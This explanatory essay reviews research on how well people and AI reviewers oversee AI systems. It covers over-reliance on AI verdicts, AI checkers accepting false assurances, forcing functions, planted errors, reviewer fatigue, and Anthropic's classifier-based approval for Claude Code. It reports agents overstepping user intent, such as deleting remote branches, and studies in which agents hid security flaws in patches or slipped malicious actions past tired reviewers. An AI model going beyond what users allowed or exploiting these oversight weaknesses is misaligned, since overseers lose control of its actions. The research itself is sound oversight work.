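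Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the increase in procedures as a possible confounder. They also note that detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after).

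Others accept the result but dispute the word "deskilling". In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". In their view, doctors with a reliable tool spend less effort watching for growths and more on other parts of the examination, such as exposing areas that are hard to see. That is possible, but the Polish study did not measure where the doctors focused their attention. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

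A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable:

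| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Across all the Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the tool was gone were 0.95 times the odds before they had it (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). The figure in Poland was about 0.7. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a small one is possible. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

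A difference in study design might reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become used to searching less thoroughly without losing the ability to search well. Budzyń and colleagues have called for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors alternate between periods with and without AI. Such trials could test this explanation if they measured unaided performance both during a period of AI use and well after it.

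## Does help from an AI make reviewers more careful or more trusting?

A reviewer who gets help from an AI will probably feel more confident, whether or not she checks more carefully. So researchers have to measure her accuracy separately from her confidence, especially on the cases the AI gets wrong.

### People who beat the chatbot

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, a conversation with a chatbot. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers use the experts' answers only to grade the results. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a more capable AI, except that the researchers can check afterwards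 whether they succeeded.

The participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. One set came from exams in specialised subjects. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. The chatbot was a model with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current models.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
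|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the chatbot did about ten points better than the model and far better than they did alone. Their confidence also rose, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the stories. Their final confidence was close to their actual accuracy on the stories, but on the exam questions they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. When the researchers combined the participants' exam answers, the ones the group held with the highest possible confidence (99%) were right only 81% of the time.

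The participants also described how they questioned the chatbot. On the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others restarted the conversation for each of the four options and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the text.

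The experiment was small, with five people working on each task. The researchers left out the best person in each group, who had outperformed the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which would be impossible in oversight tasks with no known answer. This feedback doesn't seem to have taught participants much, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of their work.

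### Answer if you know, defer if you don't

Recchia and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and doubted that clever questioning explained the results. On the exam questions, people who got the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. People may have asked more about harder questions, so this does not show that questioning lowered accuracy. But it fits a strategy in which people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer without checking it.

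This strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose a reviewer answers two-choice questions with a model that is right 75% of the time. She knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and those she doesn't. If the model's accuracy is a, her score is

k + (1 − k)a.

| Share she knows | Alone, guessing the rest | Model alone | Deferring on the rest |
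|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 75% | 76% |

In the first row, she accepts all 15 mistakes the model makes on the 60 questions in every 100 that she can't answer herself. She still scores ten points higher than the model, which makes the oversight look successful. Her advantage is k(1 − a), so it almost disappears when the questions are too hard for her, which is when she would need scalable oversight.

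The formula also fits the exam results of Bowman and colleagues surprisingly well. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 57%, as the participants did alone. The model also scored 57.2% on its own. If that person deferred to the model on the questions they didn't know, instead of guessing, they would score 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4% with the chatbot. The match is partly luck, because the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. If so, deferring would have scored less than 75.6%, and skilful questioning could explain some of the participants' improvement.

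The strategy can't explain the story results, because people had no time to read the stories and so knew few answers to begin with. In the story task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages. People could check an answer by looking up a quotation, which may be why the chatbot helped.

Whether deferring to the AI counts as success depends on the aim. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) defines synergy as gains that neither the person nor the AI could have produced alone, including gains from choosing well whose answer to use. By that definition, the reviewer who knows 40% of the answers has achieved synergy. Her work should satisfy an employer who only wants good answers, but it adds no oversight on the questions she doesn't understand.

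### Research that confirmed the wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then tried to design experiments in which this strategy wouldn't work. They used two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language that very few people speak. In the first experiment, described in the longer version of *Confirmation bias*, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly one of each person's four wrong.

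People were right about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot gave the right answer in conversation. In 40, people noticed that it contradicted itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. But the overall figures imply that people also missed roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, which is more than the 72 they gained.

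Half of the participants first read an argument that the model had written for each answer. When the model was wrong, they were more accurate than participants who saw no arguments. Their overall accuracy was also higher (73% compared with 69%), but the arguments did not significantly increase how much the conversation improved accuracy.

These participants spent about seven minutes on each question and had no other source to consult. For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 a question to do online research. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, in these steps:

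1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and updated their probabilities.
3. They searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Half of them also received a list of six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The list for that task included a high-priority suggestion to look up the two verbs that differed between the translations.

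The research questions did not help. Freelancers who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, the freelancers were no more accurate than someone who had accepted every answer unchecked.

However, reading GPT-4's answer made people more likely to believe it, and the research then increased their confidence further, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. One participant whose confidence in a wrong answer had risen explained that nothing had specifically disputed it. Another wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

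A search that finds no problem is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on whether the search would have found a problem if there was one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. A reviewer who finds nothing should raise her confidence only to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

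Her confidence in a wrong answer should drop to zero one time in five and rise to 79% otherwise, averaging 63%. If people correctly weigh what they find, research should lower their confidence in wrong answers on average. The freelancers instead became more confident in wrong answers, which suggests that they treated support for some of GPT-4's claims as support for its conclusion.

The research questions may have failed because many of them were poor. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, an expert judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% even of those it had marked as high priority. In the first of two waves, people given the list of research questions did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The researchers suggest that some may have followed the list mechanically instead of thinking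 about the answer. In the second wave, with revised instructions and a $15 bonus for correct answers, the list made no difference.

A model newer than GPT-4 might suggest better research questions. But it would also make fewer mistakes, and those it did make would probably be harder to find. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply to these simple kinds of help, not to methods such as a debate with several rounds.

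### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers who prefer the term "amplified oversight", divided the work between people and an AI and varied what people could see of the AI's output. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had already determined which sentences were accurate.

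The AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

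However, people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the majority human vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

The researchers then compared nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, with different raters for each. They warned all the raters that the help could be misleading. The table shows how often individual raters were right in four of the ten conditions. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures.

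| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed explanations, each with a verdict | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, even though the scores were fairly accurate and were low on these sentences. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which was not quite statistically significant.

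Quotations without a conclusion were the only kind of help that made raters more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Raters still had to decide what the quotations showed, so they couldn't just agree with the AI. The AI may also have found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The two explanations resembled a one-round debate, with one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Showing both removed the over-reliance that a single explanation had caused, but also the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the explanations because together they were twice as long as the next longest kind of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides.

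Which display works best depends on how often the AI is right. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised raters' accuracy by about 7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If raters always reacted this way, adding them would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could therefore choose the display that makes its reviewers worst at catching the AI's mistakes.

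In a further round, the researchers collected enough ratings from people who had seen the quotations to take majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. This is one of the clearest cases of people and an AI doing better together than either did alone. But some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

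People also never saw about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes. The AI made about 236 errors, with about 111 among the 280 sentences that people checked and about 125 among the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 errors remained, including those 125. Having people check only the sentences on which the AI is less confident makes good use of their time, but it can't catch the errors the AI makes with high confidence.

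### When reviewers improve

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. The raters had become much better at the task and were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. Dividing the work still gave a higher overall accuracy, 90.3%, than using the AI alone.

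A skilled rater has less to gain than a novice from an AI that is right 60% of the time, and more to lose by agreeing with it. The right kind of help can therefore change within months, as reviewers gain experience or the AI improves. If a company tests its review tool only once, with new staff, the tool could make those same people worse at reviewing once they have experience.

Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance either. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among raters without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those without help. They may have thought that agreeing with the AI was the best way to earn the bonus.

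### How typical are these results?

In most experiments, reviewers with AI help do worse than the person or the AI working alone, whichever is better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare results from different tasks, such as medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews.

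| People with AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. They were 81% accurate at identifying birds alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

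This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the AI is better than the person. It also helps to explain the success at DeepMind, where Jain and colleagues gave people only the sentences on which they were better than the AI. This turned a task like the hotel reviews into one like the birds, where people do better than the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found almost the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. People with AI did relatively well when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though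 this is a correlation across studies and may have other causes.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. The DeepMind experiment suggests that explanations may still influence people strongly, but help them when the AI is right and mislead them about as much when it is wrong, which would leave their average accuracy unchanged.

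People may also need to find out whether they were right before they can make use of explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. None of the studies directly compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

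Bowman and colleagues gave this kind of feedback and found a large benefit from the chatbot, which fits the pattern. Overseers can also get feedback if someone mixes cases with known answers into their work. But for tasks that nobody can evaluate, they could practise only on easier cases and would have to hope the lessons carried over.

### Do AI reviewers avoid the problem?

An AI reviewer can accept a claim without checking it, even though it doesn't get tired or bored. Some AI judges did this with a critic's objections. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested for this in models that looked for security flaws in short pieces of code. The models had notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it.

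Each function with a known security flaw was paired with its repaired version. Liu and Gao sometimes replaced the true notes given to the model with false ones. A false assurance described a safety check that a flawed function did not contain. For example, a note might read that line 12 made sure a number was not negative, when line 12 did something else. A false alarm described a check as missing from a repaired function when it was there. The model could detect either kind by reading the code.

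The results for one model, deepseek-chat, show the difference:

| | False assurance, flawed code | False alarm, repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with true notes | 75% | 67% |
| Correct verdicts with false notes | 64% | 79% |
| Answers that disputed the false note | 28% | 80% |
| False claims rejected when asked to check them | 76% | 79% |

After a false alarm, the model usually went to the relevant line, found the check and concluded that the code was safe. After a false assurance, it tended to repeat the claim as fact and move on. It could identify most of the false assurances when asked to verify them, so it missed them mainly because it hadn't verified them. Part of the difference may be that showing a check is missing can be harder than finding one that exists.

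Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, having decided in advance how to analyse the results. False assurances significantly reduced the flaw detection rate in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations they studied. All eleven came from Chinese developers and nine ran without a separate reasoning stage, so stronger models that reason for longer might check more.

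In Chen's mammography experiment, too, the tool's omissions made readers less accurate but its false alarms did not. Being told that something is wrong gives both people and models a place to look. They have a reason to look elsewhere when they are told nothing or told that all is well, as when an AI reviewer reports "no issues found" to an engineer.

Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. In one attempt, Liu and Gao reworded the assurances as claims that still needed checking. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on flawed functions with false assurances from 64% to 82%, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Printing the actual line of code next to a false note had no effect, even though the line contradicted the note.

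Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, without judging the whole function. It then received the confirmed notes and a list of those the code contradicted, and gave its verdict. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the difference was not significant.

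## Which ways of organising review keep people's checks effective?

Telling reviewers to check more carefully did not reliably help Liu and Gao's AI models or Skitka's students. Researchers and companies have therefore tried changing other parts of the review, including when people see the AI's answer, how much effort a check takes and which decisions reach a person.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

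A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to prevent this by making people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

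In some conditions, workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
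| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of right answers on the meals the AI got wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also rejected more good advice. The figures imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work as well as having people answer before they see the AI's advice.

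Workers rated the forcing functions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Workers also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were not significant. Workers who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a review tool.

Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans that an AI wrote before drafting a document. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Some people first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would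 happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans significantly less often than those who considered changes, but no group differed significantly from the people who did neither exercise. The results on accuracy also depended on the analysis. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate reviews, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, their reviews were less accurate than those of people who did neither exercise.

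Answering first also requires the reviewer to be able to produce her own answer. A radiologist can read a scan before she sees the AI's marks, though this takes some extra time. But an engineer can't write her own version of a three-thousand-line pull request before reviewing it. And if a question is beyond a reviewer's ability, her first answer would be little better than a guess.

### Making errors easy to see

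People may skip checks because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it chose, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

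In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The same route written out as directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than giving no explanation, probably because it took so much effort to follow. When the researchers coloured the part of the route beyond the wall blue, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

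In another of their experiments, raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. Bonuses did not reduce it among the workers who checked emissions figures or among DeepMind's raters who saw the AI's reasoning. The higher reward may have worked because anyone can check a maze if they put in the effort.

Quicker checks also help when the reviewer bears little of the loss. The engineer who had no selfish reason to spend 2 minutes on a check that saved her 24 seconds would have one if the check took 12 seconds.

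The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Language models can give coherent reasons for wrong answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. A useful display has to show the reviewer the error, as the quotations shown to DeepMind's raters sometimes did. An approval prompt could list the files a command will delete, which might have saved the user whose agent deleted the home directory by mistake. But designers have to build such displays for each kind of error, so they can't cover errors they haven't thought of.

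### Planting errors

Airport baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports it and gives her feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

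*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90%. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, and in others it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

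If screeners recognised all of these as fakes, they detected only

(88 − 34) / (100 − 34) ≈ 82%

of the convincing ones. That is a modest correction, but realistic-looking images may still be easier to find than a threat somebody has tried to hide. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners.

It is less clear that planted targets help people find real ones. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed a four times larger share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images than when they appeared in 50%. Planting targets makes them more common, which should reverse this effect. But *Individual differences* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and these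 also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen every image.

Reviewers who know about the tests may also behave differently. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people under observation change how readily they report a target, to avoid mistakes. This benefits an employer that keeps testing, but a short trial could overstate how many errors reviewers will catch afterwards.

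The case for planting errors is stronger when the aim is to measure detection. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and also finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which the reviewer missed about 8. In Naito's example, planted errors would have revealed the drop in the reviewer's detection rate, which the company's records did not show. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, and with only 50 planted errors, the measured detection rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

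American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies using AI plant errors for reviewers to catch and share the results anonymously among them. Every planted error takes up review time, and someone must make sure that it never takes effect. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

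### Asking less often

If reviewing tires people, sending them fewer decisions could make their checks more effective. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for an AI agent. A guard program gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person. She makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, C, and then becomes less reliable with each further review. After ℓ reviews, she catches a dangerous action with probability

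r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous. When the guard sent all 125 to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only 80, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, or about 12 fewer, even though the guard itself let some of them run without review.

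An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions as cover, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a person for review. A guard that sent 26% stopped the attack every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Turan's model assumes a fatigue curve instead of measuring one, so asking reviewers less often is bound to help at some point. The model also assumes that reviewers start out perfect. Anthropic's testers got worse during a session, but they approved most dangerous commands even at the start. If real users are like them, preventing fatigue would not be enough.

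Asking too often also leads users to find ways to stop the questions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost any command.

### Rules, plans and undo

Carefully written rules could reserve people's attention for the actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

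One group decided on every action. The second group had an AI filter that let eight necessary actions run and asked them about the other ten. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Person decides every action | AI filter | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
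| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overstepping actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about (133 of 199). The group that decided on every action approved 40% of the overstepping ones. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked nothing the tasks required, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". All three groups felt about equally in control.

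Yan added people to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, but the difference was similar among those assigned at random. The reason this group approved more is less clear. Its members saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and may have been more open to those. Some of the overstepping was also fairly harmless. Across the groups, 90% of the people asked let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight.

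These results don't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. In the group with the AI filter, seven of the ten prompts were about overstepping actions, and people still approved 46% of them. But eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue over a working day.

Another option is to have people review the agent's plan, written in ordinary language, instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single requests. But people can miss flaws in plans too, as they did in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, and a plan may leave a dangerous detail unspecified. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a codebase). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only those on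 their own computer. A plan with the same wording would not have specified which branches the agent could delete.

A missed error does less harm if the action can be undone. Claude Code's automated mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because version control keeps a record that people can review afterwards. Yan suggests, but did not test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action, with the option to undo it later. Undoing an action depends on someone noticing the harm in time, and nobody can take back a leaked password. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, prevents more kinds of harm, but someone has to configure it for each new capability the agent needs.

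### A limit on the average rate of harm

Any rule for when to involve a person needs a threshold, and a designer may not know where to set it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method that adjusts the threshold according to how much harm has occurred. At every step, the agent can choose from several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The method works as follows:

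1. The agent gives each action a score, U, for how useful it is.
2. Several weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, also score each action. The penalty, Δ, is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and for the fallback.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where λ sets how cautious it is.
4. It observes the loss, from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates its caution: new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

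Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the size of each adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. After one harmful action, the system therefore needs 19 harmless ones to become as permissive as it was before.

Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1) / n,

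where λ₀ is the starting value and λ_safe is a value high enough to make the system always choose the fallback. If λ_safe were 3 and λ₀ were 0, the limit after 300 steps would be about 8.7%, and it would approach 5% over time. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

The method was tested on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each problem, and half of the time it was told to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch was the fallback. A weaker model was called ten times to score each patch and was not told what flaws to expect.

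| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its target of 5%, but it solved half as many problems as without oversight and only slightly more than with the fallback alone. A system with poor overseers can also meet the target by choosing the fallback more often, so meeting it does not show that the overseers are good.

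The proof requires that the fallback never does harm, that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it, and that the system receives the true loss after each step. Overman and Bayati extend the proof to delayed reports and to random errors that average out. A complacent reviewer's errors would not average out, because most of them would be missed harms rather than false alarms. If the system relied on her reports for the losses and she noticed only half of the harmful actions, it could hold reported harm at 5% while the true rate was 10%. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that a limit on the average loss gives little protection against rare catastrophes.

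### Replacing the reviewer

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on three of its subscription plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. An AI classifier now decides whether to allow actions that used to prompt the user for approval.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. In tests of an earlier version, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as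 one the user had agreed to.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, these rates would produce about five false alarms for every real one. That many would wear a person down, but when the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. The system goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

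This comparison can't show that automated review caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If each mode had produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, and the systems had flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic does not report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. The experiment with paid testers avoids these problems because the classifier and the people judged the same commands, but its setting was artificial.

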